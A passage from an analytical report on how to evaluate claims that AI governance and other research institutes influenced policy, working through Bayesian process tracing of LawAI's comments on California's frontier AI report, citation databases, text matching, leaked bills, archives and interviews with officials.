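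| Mention section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which already protects whistleblowers | The whistleblower section does not mention it |
| Recommend a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers | No such recommendation |
| Explain that insurance needs clear liability rules behind it | The sentence on insurance is unchanged |
| Link the lesson from fossil fuel companies to carbon pricing | The sentence is unchanged |
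| Warn against shielding AI developers from liability | A clarification that the proposed legal protection is for outside researchers |
| Put more emphasis on updating thresholds | More emphasis |
| Suggest safeguards for updating, such as regular reviews and clauses limiting a law's purpose | The section on thresholds does not include them |
| Add four considerations to a list of three for choosing a threshold | The list still has three |

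Suppose LawAI claimed that its comments had reshaped the whistleblower section. If that were true, at least one of Bullock and Arnold's three proposals should appear there, with a sensitivity of perhaps 0.90. The Type I error might be 0.20, since a proposal could also appear because somebody else had suggested the same thing. None of the three appears, so belief in the claim falls from 50 to 11 per cent. The final text is public, so secrecy cannot explain their absence. The working group's list of changes includes protection for whistleblowers who are not employees, but Bullock and Arnold had not asked for that.

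A careless search for identical text would support the opposite conclusion, because the final report and Bullock and Arnold's suggested wording share a 36-word sentence about giving whistleblowers a clear process for reporting. But Bullock and Arnold quote the start of that sentence as part of the existing draft. They evidently copied it from there and added their hotline proposal after it. The working group kept the sentence and left out the proposal. The sentence would probably have stayed in the report even if nobody had read the comments, so its Type I error is close to 1 and it is no evidence of influence.

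Weil and Arnold also had little visible success. They argued that companies have no reason to insure against harm for which they do not expect to be liable, and proposed new wording for the sentence on insurance. The working group left the sentence unchanged. The clarification about researchers may have been a response to Weil and Arnold's request for a warning, but it is much weaker than what they wanted and could also have been a response to anyone who had found the term "safe harbor" confusing.

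The changes on thresholds are more promising. Arnold and Bernardo argued that any threshold will eventually become obsolete, and that lawmakers would probably not include a way to update it unless pressed. They expected better algorithms and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) to undermine thresholds based on computing power. The working group then put more emphasis on updating and mentioned algorithmic efficiency and distillation, which it had not done before.

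However, the working group had received more than 60 submissions, and it reports that many emphasised adaptive thresholds. It also strengthened its criticism of relying on computing power alone. Arnold and Bernardo agreed that other measures should accompany computing power, but they mostly defended it as "an excellent initial filter". The working group mentions that other respondents wanted a stronger dismissal of thresholds based on computing power, and those respondents are a more likely source of that change than Arnold and Bernardo.

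A rough calculation shows how little this evidence settles. Consider the claim that LawAI's comments influenced the passages on thresholds, and start with a belief of 50 per cent:

- The added emphasis on updating has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a Type I error of 0.85, because so many others asked for it.
- The mentions of algorithmic efficiency and distillation have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a Type I error of 0.40, because both were common topics in AI policy.
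- If the working group had relied on LawAI's comments, there would be a 0.40 chance of finding one of its more distinctive suggestions, such as a purpose clause, and otherwise a 0.10 chance. None is there.

The likelihood ratios are 1.12, 1.5 and 0.67. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, together they raise belief only from 50 to 53 per cent. Someone else might choose different values, but they would have to explain why a request that many people made is good evidence that one of them had influence.

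A prior of 50 per cent is also generous. Separately from the submissions, 24 outside experts had reviewed the draft, including Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Any of them might have raised the same points in private. With a prior of 10 per cent, the same evidence would raise the probability to 11 per cent.

The working group summarised the submissions without naming their authors, as it had led respondents to expect. Some respondents published their own, including the civil liberties group CDT (2025), the Greenlining Institute (2025), which works for communities of colour, and The App Association (2025), which represents small businesses and startups. Respondents wanted different changes to section 1.3. The AI Alliance, in *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, wanted it to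 explain why additional AI regulation was needed at all, while Weil and Arnold wanted it to recommend clear liability rules. The working group may have left the section's sentence on insurance unchanged simply to avoid choosing between its critics.

LawAI's satisfaction with the final report is very weak evidence that it influenced the report, because it had already agreed with much of the draft. Arnold and Bernardo began with five points they approved of, and Bullock and Arnold applauded the decision to discuss whistleblowers at all. LawAI might well have been satisfied with a final version that ignored every request. Suppose the probability that LawAI would say it was satisfied was 0.95 if it had influenced the report and 0.80 if it had not. Its statement would then raise the probability of influence from 50 to only 54 per cent.

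The AI Whistleblower Initiative was more critical. Its *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* praised the group for showing the importance of the subject but said its recommendations fell short of international best practice. LawAI's statement is also slightly at odds with the comments themselves, each of which says that its opinions are the authors' own and not LawAI's. Such disclaimers are common in research, but they make it less clear whose recommendations LawAI is describing as its own.

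The working group could probably settle the matter. Some of the people who wrote the report also analysed the feedback, so there may be notes or tracked changes that show why someone added the word "distillation". The group could discuss LawAI's comments without breaking its promise of privacy, since LawAI has published them and could consent. Until then, LawAI could fairly say that it asked for more emphasis on updating thresholds, as many others did, and that the final report includes it. LawAI deserves some credit for publishing its comments, which made even this limited check possible.

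### How bias gets into the numbers

People who want a claim to be true can distort the calculation even if their arithmetic is correct. Befani distinguishes three forms of confirmation bias. Evaluators may search more thoroughly for contacts between officials and their preferred organisation than for contacts with its rivals. They may forget a rival publication. They may also read too much into what they find. For example, when an official on good terms with the organisation credits it with a decision, the evaluator may not consider other explanations for the compliment.

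All three make the Type I error look lower than it is. An evaluator who forgets that several groups used the same wording might give identical text a Type I error of 0.05 instead of 0.30, and so report a belief of 91 per cent instead of 63. Someone at LawAI who noticed "distillation" in the final report would naturally remember Arnold and Bernardo's comments, but probably not 60 submissions from other people.

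Bias also lowers estimates of sensitivity, so Befani trusts high values more than low ones when the evaluator or the client wants the claim to be true. High sensitivity makes the claim easier to refute, and a high Type I error makes it harder to confirm.

She advises evaluators to look as hard for evidence that would refute a claim as for evidence that would confirm it, and to test at least a handful of competing explanations. Evaluators can also ask other people for the probabilities. In the Sheffield method, experts discuss their estimates and try to agree. Cooke's method keeps them apart and combines their answers mathematically, while the Delphi method allows a limited, controlled exchange of views. For a claim about a confidential memo, the best-informed experts are likely to be officials and people at rival institutes. Because both groups may have an interest in the answer, there is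 reason to prefer a method that keeps the experts apart.

Another safeguard is to set the probabilities before collecting the evidence, so that nobody can adjust them to fit it. On 8 April 2025, LawAI could have written down which of its twelve requests were distinctive, and how likely each was to appear in the final report with and without its help. It might have put the probability of appearing without its help (the Type I error) at 0.10 for a reference to section 1102.5 and 0.85 for more emphasis on updating. LawAI would then have known in advance that more emphasis on updating would be very weak evidence of its influence.

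The weakness of this approach is that nobody can list every useful trace beforehand. LawAI, for example, would probably not have predicted a clarification about researchers. An evaluator has to decide how much weight to give such unexpected evidence after seeing it, and should disclose this. An institute that knew its evaluator was looking for distinctive wording might also put odd phrases into its submissions, which would make its influence easier to trace without improving the advice.

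Evaluators can also give evidence too little weight. Befani warns that people tend to change their minds less than the evidence warrants, especially when they have several weak but independent pieces. A sceptical funder who dismissed six separate pieces of weak evidence because none was conclusive would be misjudging their weight, just as an institute would be if it treated one friendly email as proof.

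### The argument over Bayesian process tracing

Some political scientists doubt that the numbers help. Sherry Zaks argued in *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2021) that Bayesian process tracing, as researchers then practised it, introduced more bias than it corrected. Zaks questioned four claims made by the method's supporters: that it allows valid conclusions when researchers move back and forth between theory and evidence, that the order of the evidence does not matter, that it deals fully with rival explanations, and that it guards against confirmation bias. Zaks also questioned whether the method was worth the time it takes to learn.

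Andrew Bennett, Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* (2022) that the doubts rested largely on misunderstandings. One dispute was about explanations that can both be true, because Bayesian comparisons normally require rival explanations to exclude each other. A working group, for example, might easily have listened to both LawAI and others. Bennett and his colleagues answered that researchers can treat each combination as a separate explanation, which here would mean LawAI alone, the others alone, or both together.

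That solves the logical problem, but the list soon becomes long. Five possible sources have 31 combinations, and the California working group had more than 60 submissions. Befani avoids the long list by comparing each claim only with its own denial. In her example, broad agreement between two documents raises belief in the first organisation's influence to 66 per cent and in another's to 57 per cent. The figures add up to more than 100 because both may have had influence. Her method is easier to use, but it does not show which organisation mattered more.

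Bennett and his colleagues are right that, mathematically, the order of the evidence does not affect the result, provided that each probability takes account of the evidence already considered. But Befani's difficulty with estimating such probabilities suggests that Zaks had a point about practice, because evaluators may give inconsistent answers.

They also disagreed about explanations that researchers think of after seeing some of the evidence. Bennett and his colleagues judge an explanation by how well the evidence separates it from others, not by when somebody thought of it. But an institute that reads a final report and then picks the request that matches it has also selected the evidence. An evaluator of LawAI's comments would have to count all twelve requests, including the ones that failed.

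Neither side's argument requires an evaluator to put a number on every email. An evaluator with limited time could do the arithmetic only for the two or three pieces of evidence on which the claim depends and describe the others in words. For most claims of policy influence, the Type I error deserves the most discussion, because estimating it requires the evaluator to find out who else was giving the same advice.

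## Citations, matching text and records released later

Process tracing suits a single decision that an evaluator can study for weeks. Computers can search millions of documents for some of the same traces, such as a paper cited in a ministry's footnotes or a think tank's sentence repeated in a bill. They can search only public documents, but private records sometimes become public later through information requests, leaks and archives.

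### How a citation database works

Overton, launched in 2019, is a searchable index of policy documents. Its software reads the full text of each document, picks out text that looks like a reference, and searches for it in Crossref, a registry of academic publications. When it finds a match, it records the publication's DOI, a permanent identifying code. It finds references to other policy documents by searching its own index.

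Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, analysed a copy of the database from June 2025, with 17.5 million documents from 2,534 sources. Only 7.7 per cent of the documents cite any research. Government documents cite it least often:

| Publisher | Share of all documents | Share of its documents that cite research | Share of all documents citing research (calculated) |
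|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% | about 52% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 8.0% | 20.9% | about 22% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% | about 24% |
| Others, such as charities and open repositories | 0.3% | 68.3% | about 3% |

The last column matters to anyone reading an impact report because Overton counts think tank publications as policy documents. Nearly a quarter of the documents that cite research therefore come from think tanks. If one AI governance institute cites another's paper, the cited institute can report a "policy citation" even if no official has seen it. A funder should ask how many of an institute's citations come from governments.

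Overton also misses many references. Its matching errs towards missing real references rather than recording false ones, and it has trouble with references in Chinese and Japanese and with publications that have no DOI. Many AI governance institutes publish reports on their own websites without a DOI, and Overton can find references to these reports only if it already indexes the institute as a policy source. The United States accounts for 40 per cent of Overton's documents, and 67 per cent are in English, so a network that advises the government in Beijing would barely appear in it.

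Citation rates also vary by subject: Murat and colleagues found that documents about law cite research least, and documents about health and economics cite it most. In *Overton*, Szomszor and Adie (2022) concluded that the Overton database has enough citations to support analysis in some fields, such as health, economics, social care and the environment. Adie works for Overton and has a reason to claim broad coverage, which makes the limited list more persuasive. AI governance is closer to law than to health because its main products are rules, so its documents may also cite little research.

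### Four paths from research to AI policy

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied citation analysis to AI in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?* They collected 9,963 policy documents about AI and more than 1.6 million links between those documents and research articles, then sorted the links in two ways.

A policy document's link to an article is direct if the document cites the article itself, and indirect if it cites another policy document that does. The link has "reinforcement" if several citation paths connect the document to the article. For example, a national AI strategy might cite both an article and an international report that cites the same article. Cao and colleagues think reinforcement is often a sign of stronger influence.

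Links can be direct or indirect, and with or without reinforcement, which gives four pathways. The two direct pathways account for 3.41 and 2.81 per cent of links, and the two indirect ones for 44.95 and 48.83 per cent. About 94 per cent of links are therefore indirect, and roughly half of all links have reinforcement.

EU bodies and intergovernmental organisations tended to cite research indirectly and by several paths, as did documents on education, the economy and the environment. National governments, such as those of Spain and Singapore, were more likely to cite it directly, with less reinforcement.

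American policymakers and governments in many other countries drew on articles from the United States. Articles from EU countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Italy, were used mainly by the EU and intergovernmental organisations. Documents from these organisations were often the middle step in indirect paths, and the final document often came from the same region or type of institution as the middle one. Social science was more common on indirect and reinforced paths, though natural science was becoming more important.

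Cao and colleagues call indirect citation a form of impact, which is generous, because a large indirect share is partly a result of long bibliographies. Suppose a ministry's strategy cites ten articles and one international report that cites 300 others. The strategy then has 310 links to articles, 97 per cent of them indirect, although its authors may have read only the report's summary. If the published shares apply to all 1.6 million links, the average AI policy document has about ten direct links and 150 indirect ones.

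Even so, the pathways can help evaluators decide where to look. If most research reaches governments through intergovernmental reports, an institute's best evidence of influence may come from the staff who drafted such a report rather than from national officials. An evaluator could interview those staff about one article. Cao and colleagues did something similar using documents, tracing the network of articles and policy documents behind the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The Blueprint was not binding, so even a complete path from an article to its text would not show that the article influenced a binding rule.

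### Citations without influence and influence without citations

An official may write a paragraph first and look for references afterwards. The footnotes then reflect what a search engine or a colleague suggested, and the policy would have been the same without them. One document in Overton's index has 14,633 research references, too many for each to have changed its authors' minds.

Politics also affects who gets cited. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) studied 2 million American policy documents from 1998 to 2021. Think tanks were the most common source of the documents drawing on science that government bodies cited. But congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. We would expect this pattern if committees often choose research to support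 positions they already hold, as Weiss thought politicians usually did. A think tank's citations could therefore rise after an election without its work becoming any better or more persuasive.

Kim and colleagues measure a think tank's "influence" by how often other think tanks cite it and how central it is in the citation network. That may be a reasonable measure of standing among think tanks, but it contains no information about decisions.

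Papers may also be cited because of a scientist's position rather than their content. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) linked 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations to their authors. According to a later abstract on The Living Library, between 0.7 and 4.4 per cent of authors, depending on the field, accounted for 30 per cent of the cited papers. These scientists often sat on the same advisory bodies. If a scientist advises a panel and the panel's report cites the scientist's papers, the advice may have mattered much more than the papers, or the scientist may simply have suggested the references.

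Research can influence policy without being cited. Overton itself tells researchers not to worry if their work isn't cited, because policy documents cite less than 6 per cent of academic research. Murat and colleagues suggest that officials sometimes consult evidence without citing it in the final text. Statutes rarely have footnotes, and an official who learned something in a private briefing usually has nothing to cite.

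Suppose officials who use a paper cite it one time in ten, and officials who have not used it cite it one time in a hundred. If the probability that officials used the paper starts at 50 per cent, finding a citation would raise it to 91 per cent, while finding none would lower it only to 48 per cent. The citation is much weaker evidence of influence. Officials who had already made up their minds might be as likely to cite a supportive paper as officials it had persuaded, in which case the citation would be no evidence of influence at all.

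### Comparing texts by computer

Software can also look for borrowed wording, even when nobody cites a source. One approach measures edit distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn one text into another. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (2016) presents one such algorithm, DocuToads, and applies it to 20 pieces of EU legislation. For each, it compares the Council's version, the Parliament's version and the final law in pairs, for a total of 60 comparisons. If the Council's version needs few changes to become the final law and the Parliament's needs many, that suggests the Council got more of its wording into the law.

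The number of edits measures how much the text changed, which can differ greatly from how much the law changed. Replacing "shall" with "may" in a clause on testing AI models is a single edit, but it turns a duty into an option. Reordering the chapters might take hundreds of edits without changing anyone's obligations.

Another approach is to look for similar meaning as well as similar words. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) compares public documents from lobby groups with public texts by members of the Parliament. It defines a link as a convergence of views on a policy issue. The main difficulty is the lack of ground truth, a list of known cases of influence against which to check the results. Without one, a program may find thousands of links, but nobody can tell what share of them reflects real influence.

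Large searches also find coincidental matches. A program that compared 200 passages of the California report on frontier AI with 60 of the submissions to its working group would make 12,000 comparisons. If it wrongly flagged one unrelated pair in a thousand, it would report about 12 false matches, and an institute could cite any of them in its annual report as evidence of influence.

A genuine match still does not show who wrote the words first. For example, a text-matching program would have flagged the sentence that LawAI had quoted from the California draft. Publication dates help only a little, because an institute may have sent officials a memo months before publishing it, and officials may have shown the institute a draft. The private memo where the wording originated may also be missing from the documents searched. Matching text is therefore best used to choose cases for process tracing,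 in which researchers can weigh rival explanations for each match.

A campaign against the EU's Digital Omnibus shows how easily readers can skip that step. The European Commission proposed this package of changes to digital laws, including the AI Act, in November 2025. *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, compares the package with the positions of large technology companies. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026) reports that seven of the eight changes those two groups examined were close matches for industry positions, and concludes that the industry appears to have done the drafting.

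These seven matches are in position, which is weaker evidence than shared wording, and they would count for less if the Commission had ignored fifty other demands. A Commission that wanted to cut regulation for its own economic reasons would also have taken positions similar to the industry's on many questions. The comparison still makes industry influence more likely, and it gives investigators seven specific changes to ask about. They would need the Commission's internal papers to establish who drafted those changes.

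### Information requests and registers

Anyone may ask for such papers, including the institute that claims to have influenced them. In the example of the memo on reporting thresholds, the institute could request the ministry's correspondence about the memo and every draft of the rule. Few institutes may want to do this, because officials could take a formal request as a sign of distrust. The law also leaves large gaps in each jurisdiction:

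| Route | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information requests | Cover federal agencies but not Congress. Agencies have 20 working days to respond, though many take far longer. Exemptions include classified records and, for 25 years, internal deliberations | Public bodies have 20 working days, or longer to weigh the public interest. Exemptions include policy advice and information received in confidence. The intelligence agencies are outside the Act | Institutions have 15 working days and can take 15 more. Exceptions include security, international relations, commercial interests and internal deliberations |
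| Lobbying and meeting records | Lobbyists report each quarter on the issues they raised and the agencies or chambers they contacted, but need not name the officials | The statutory register covers only consultant lobbyists. Departments publish brief lists of ministers' meetings | Most organisations must register before meeting members of the Parliament, with some exceptions |
| Archives | Automatic declassification generally comes after 25 years, with exemptions | Departments generally transfer records after 20 years, and can keep sensitive ones closed | Institutions generally open their archives after 30 years, with exceptions |

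Released records can settle a narrow point, such as whether a memo arrived before a ministry finished its draft. But officials may black out the sentences in which they discussed the memo, since those are most likely to count as internal deliberation.

Registers are better at measuring activity. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) cites an analysis by the advocacy group Public Citizen that found 406 federal lobbyists mentioned data centres in their 2025 filings, up from 78 in 2023. That is good evidence of growing interest in the subject. The filings do not include what the lobbyists handed over, and a researcher who spends only a small part of their time lobbying may not have to register. A comparison based on registers would therefore tend to overstate how active companies are relative to research institutes.

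### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave members of Congress a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill. No information request would have uncovered it, because the US Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, and a lobbying report would have listed the subject but not the text. Outsiders could read the draft only because Politico published it on 16 October. Although this draft was company lobbying rather than research, a research institute could also share a draft privately with Congress.

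*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft bill would let the government block an AI model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

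The leak showed that Anthropic had drafted detailed legislation and was circulating it among lawmakers, but not that any of them had adopted its text. The main AI safety bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, had been before the House since July. In Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, a critic judges the Anthropic draft much weaker than that bill, so the FRONTIER Act is hardly evidence that the draft succeeded.

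An evaluator could now compare future bills with the leaked text, but would have to choose the passages carefully. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion mirror California's AI laws, so a later bill with the same numbers might have taken them from California. A match on a less common provision, such as the requirement for registered evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, would be better evidence that a bill drew on the leaked text.

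Even that test became harder after Politico published the draft on 16 October. Until then, unusual wording shared by a bill and the draft would have been good evidence that the bill's sponsor had received a copy from Anthropic, but now any congressional aide could have copied it from Politico.

The leak also prompted several days of criticism from AI safety advocates, after which Anthropic told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Nobody can now observe what the original would have achieved in private. The critics may have had some influence, though not on every point. LawAI's Charlie Bullock had objected that the draft set no licensing requirement for evaluators, but the promised rewrite concerned state laws.

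Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting the company's approach, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He also said that he had not read the text, and that his staff had gone beyond their task by turning concepts into a complete document. If offices did ask for the language, they were already interested in legislating, and Anthropic had a chance to shape the content. This is the company's own account, given after an embarrassing leak. The offices could confirm it, but Amodei does not appear to have named them.

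Leaks are also a poor sample of private influence. People usually leak documents that are controversial or useful to them, so a dull technical memo that improved a rule is unlikely to appear in Politico. An evaluator who relied on leaks would see far more company lobbying and political conflict than ordinary advice.

### RAND's study of air bases

Archives are slower than leaks but can be much more complete. One of the best-known claims of influence on security policy concerns RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force in its early years. In the early 1950s, the Air Force planned to send bombers to overseas bases in wartime and attack the Soviet Union from there. A RAND team led by Albert Wohlstetter argued that a surprise attack could destroy many bombers on the ground, and favoured keeping them in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refuelling.

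*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), the team's full report, compared ways of basing the bomber force in the years 1956 to 1961. Wohlstetter and colleagues worked out how costs and losses depended on each base's distance from its targets and supplies, and on the enemy's ability to attack it. The conclusions were for the Air Force, which had paid for the report. Outsiders can now read it in the Nautilus Institute's online copy, released under the US Freedom of Information Act.

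The full report of April 1954 already described the overseas system as "formerly programmed", so the plan had changed before the report appeared. The report therefore cannot have caused that change, although the study is usually said to have persuaded the Air Force to abandon its plans for operating from overseas.

Research might have influenced a decision even if the report on it was published afterwards. Szalai (2014), in *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove*, an archive-based dissertation on RAND's influence, traces the study behind a 1954 report from an earlier report, R-244-S, through briefings to an Air Force committee and the Air Force Council. An evaluator who knew only the 1954 publication date would wrongly reject a claim about those briefings. AI governance institutes often brief officials before publishing, so evaluators could easily make the same mistake with their work.

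Later events count against the broadest version of the claim. In a follow-up study, RAND warned that a well-planned surprise attack could still prevent a large retaliatory strike, and that deterrence would lack an adequate basis unless defence plans were "drastically altered". RAND probably would not have written this if the bases study had fixed the problem that Wohlstetter's team identified. The Air Force also kept medium bombers on nuclear alert in England, Morocco and Spain from 1957 to 1965, so it did not bring all its bombers home. The study may have helped to end one plan without determining what replaced it.

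Szalai treats why the study made sense to its audience and whether the Air Force implemented it as separate questions. He argues that RAND's ideas about nuclear strategy lasted more because they could support many arguments that sounded "scientific" and "rational" than because they matched reality.

RAND also had advantages that few AI governance institutes share. In an account of its first fifty years, RAND says the Air Force gave it wide access to information about operations, intelligence and plans. This access probably made its advice more useful, but it also makes credit harder to assign, since some of the ideas in a RAND briefing may have come from the officers who supplied the information.

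The archives also document failures, including an earlier RAND study of strategic bombing that Szalai describes. Anyone who judged RAND by the bases study alone would overestimate how often its briefings succeeded. But the dissertation that compares the two studies appeared sixty years after the 1954 report, and a funder deciding whether to renew a grant needs an answer sooner.

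## Interviews with officials and independent evaluations in secretive fields

An evaluator who cannot wait decades for the archives to open can ask officials what happened. But officials have their own reasons for preferring certain answers, and a badly worded question can push them towards a favourable answer.

### How to ask

In an open interview, the evaluator starts with a few topics and follows up on whatever the official brings up. This is a good way to learn about a rival memo that nobody outside the ministry had heard of, though two interviewers may get different accounts. In structured testimony, each official answers the same questions about the same decision, often in writing, so the evaluator can compare the answers. The UK's assessment of university research accepts written testimonials from officials. Surveys reach more people and can be anonymous, but this may help little if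 only five people read a confidential memo.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the institute's memo supplied the design of the ministry's reporting threshold, and thinks it as likely as not. The probabilities in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how much the question matters:

| Question | Favourable answer | Chance if the memo supplied the design | Chance if it did not | Belief after this answer | Belief after any other answer |
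|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the institute's memo helpful? | Yes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 58% | 14% |
| What did you change after reading the memo? | The design | 0.50 | 0.10 | 83% | 36% |
| Where did the design come from? | The memo | 0.30 | 0.03 | 91% | 42% |

If an evaluator asks an official whether a memo influenced a policy's design, a "yes" is little better evidence than a polite thank-you email. The evaluator has to ask where the design came from before naming the memo. Many officials will have forgotten, but few would name the memo themselves if it had played no part.

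The consultancy ORS Impact faced these choices in 2019 and 2020, when it evaluated the MacArthur Foundation's grants on nuclear weapons. Its interview questions, which the MacArthur Foundation (2021) published, start well by having officials describe how they gathered information about nuclear issues and whom they dealt with. But the next question, "What's the value of this information to you", assumes that it has some. An official who thought the briefings worthless would have had to contradict the interviewer to say so.

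Some of the other questions were better. ORS planned to ask outside experts which groups had the most influence before mentioning MacArthur's programme, and to ask grantees what they had seen, heard or read that showed whether their efforts had worked, which asks for evidence and allows for failure. However, a question for experts who had advised the US envoy Steve Biegun before a summit with North Korea first told them that he had referred to their analysis, then asked how far he had endorsed it.

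### The bellwether method

Evaluators can also hide from interviewees what they are most interested in. The Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* describes how the project did this in California, where the David and Lucile Packard Foundation was funding a campaign for universal preschool. The evaluators interviewed "bellwethers", influential people whose jobs require them to follow many policy issues. They included legislators, journalists, business representatives and funders.

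The bellwethers knew that the interview would cover education policy for children, but not that it would focus on preschool. The interviewer first asked them for the three issues at the top of California's policy agenda, on any subject. Later questions narrowed to preschool, including how likely the state was to adopt it within five years and who its main advocates and opponents were. If many people name preschool before the interviewer does, it has probably reached the agenda. Innovation Network's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* specifies that at least some of the bellwethers should have no connection to the issue.

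Repeating the interviews can show change. On AEA365, a blog for evaluators, one evaluator describes using the method before and after a campaign for library funding. A rise in unprompted mentions would show that libraries had become more prominent, but not that the campaign caused this.

An evaluator of AI governance work could tell 40 legislators and officials that an interview was about technology policy, and ask only late in the interview whose advice on AI they found useful. If 12 of them named the same institute, that would be good evidence of its reputation, but much weaker evidence that it had influenced a particular rule. The method also favours well-known organisations. If a discreet institute supplied one clause of a rule, only two or three people might know, and none might be in the sample. The method would therefore work better for evaluating a campaign like ControlAI's than a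 confidential memo.

In a small field, interviewees may also guess whose work the evaluator is assessing, especially if they know who is paying for the interviews.

### Why officials exaggerate, keep quiet or forget

An official loses nothing by calling a memo useful, and may please a friend by doing so. Some officials hope to work at a think tank or used to work at one, like the former LawAI scholars at the EU's AI Office. Others depend on the same funder as the organisation under evaluation. For example, MacArthur funded fellows in the offices of members of Congress, and ORS acknowledges that fellows might overstate their influence to keep that support.

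Officials can also understate an organisation's influence. A duty of confidentiality may prevent them from discussing a memo. A minister who has presented a rule as the government's own idea will not want to credit outsiders, and a regulator may worry about seeming too close to them. An official who admits to copying a number from a memo, when taking the credit would be easier, is more convincing than one who merely praises the memo.

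People often remember an idea but forget where they got it, and a messy decision can seem orderly in hindsight. ORS's questions about Iran went back to 2013, at least six years before the interviews. One question was when experts had learned of the secret negotiations between the United States and Iran. This is useful to ask in a secretive field because experts who did not know about the talks could not observe their own influence on them.

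ORS names the incentives to overstate but does not estimate how much they distorted the answers. An evaluator could get a rough measure by asking officials which papers on a list they used for a decision, and including one paper published after the decision. If three in ten officials choose the late paper, the Type I error rate for any paper on the list, meaning the chance that an official who did not use it chooses it, is probably around 0.30. Even if officials always chose the papers they had used, an official's choice of a paper could then raise the probability that they used it from 50 per cent to only 77 per cent.

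### The MacArthur Foundation's nuclear programme

In nuclear policy, as in AI governance, a fairly small group of experts advises officials who often cannot say what they did with the advice. Between October 2014 and June 2020, MacArthur's Nuclear Challenges programme made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations. It aimed to end the production of uranium and plutonium usable in weapons and to eliminate existing stockpiles. Its theory of change was that research and dialogue would help stabilise the system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025, making a global agreement on these materials possible by 2030.

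*Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020) reports ORS's evaluation, which combined interviews with surveys, documents, a scorecard of legislators' actions and an analysis of tweets by members of Congress. MacArthur commissioned the work, and its staff reviewed the interview questions and helped choose the interviewees, so ORS was independent of the grantees but less independent of the funder.

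According to an account of ORS's methods published by the MacArthur Foundation (2021), 101 of the 146 interviews were with grantees or with fellows in the programme the foundation funded, and only 21 were with officials. ORS found most of these officials through grantees, who could choose not to suggest anyone if doing so might damage a relationship. It interviewed just over half of the 40 officials it identified. It reached no officials from non-Western governments and had particular trouble reaching those above senior level, whose motives often matter most. Some grantees also held back information to protect their contacts.

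ORS describes officials as a source of "objective input" about grantees' influence, but that is doubtful when the grantees choose which officials to refer. Suppose an institute has briefed 40 officials and influenced ten. It refers the evaluator to 12 of them, including all ten. If the evaluator interviews six of the 12 at random, about five will truthfully say that the institute influenced them, although it influenced only one in four of the officials it briefed.

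Some officials also told ORS that grantees misunderstood what drives legislators' decisions and when to approach them. This criticism is some reason to take these officials' favourable comments seriously, since it shows they were not simply being polite.

Gienapp and colleagues found progress on the programme's short-term aims. Grantees had produced credible proposals, made officials more aware of nuclear issues and contributed to some national decisions. But the treaty system was "considerably weaker" than when the programme began, and there was no clear "line of sight" from the work so far to the goals for 2025 and 2030.

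The evidence for the national decisions varies. Grantees had argued for years against a plant in South Carolina that would have turned surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel, and officials agreed that outside experts had shaped the debate. The government cancelled the project in 2018. But the expected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion by 2014, so the government might have cancelled the plant without any advice from researchers.

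The case that grantees influenced submarine fuel research is stronger. American naval submarines run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in weapons. Grantees proposed research into a safer fuel, and in 2016 Congress began spending $5 million a year on it. Congressional staff confirmed that grantees had promoted the research. Naval officials were resistant, so Congress would have been less likely to fund it without the grantees.

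ORS also found that senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills during the most recent Congress. But a senator who cares about nuclear weapons is more likely both to want a fellow and to introduce a bill, and ORS acknowledges that it is unclear whether members would have acted the same way without a fellow. ORS could not interview the members who had hosted fellows, or their staff. The report still includes hosts among those who "reported greater awareness", without explaining how ORS learned this.

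### The decision to end the programme

The MacArthur Foundation announced in late 2020 that nuclear weapons would no longer be one of its main programmes. Valerie Chang, the managing director in charge, cited data from several sources, including grantees and experts, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. The foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* uses ORS's terms to explain the decision, citing the lack of a "line of sight" to the programme's goals in the time available.

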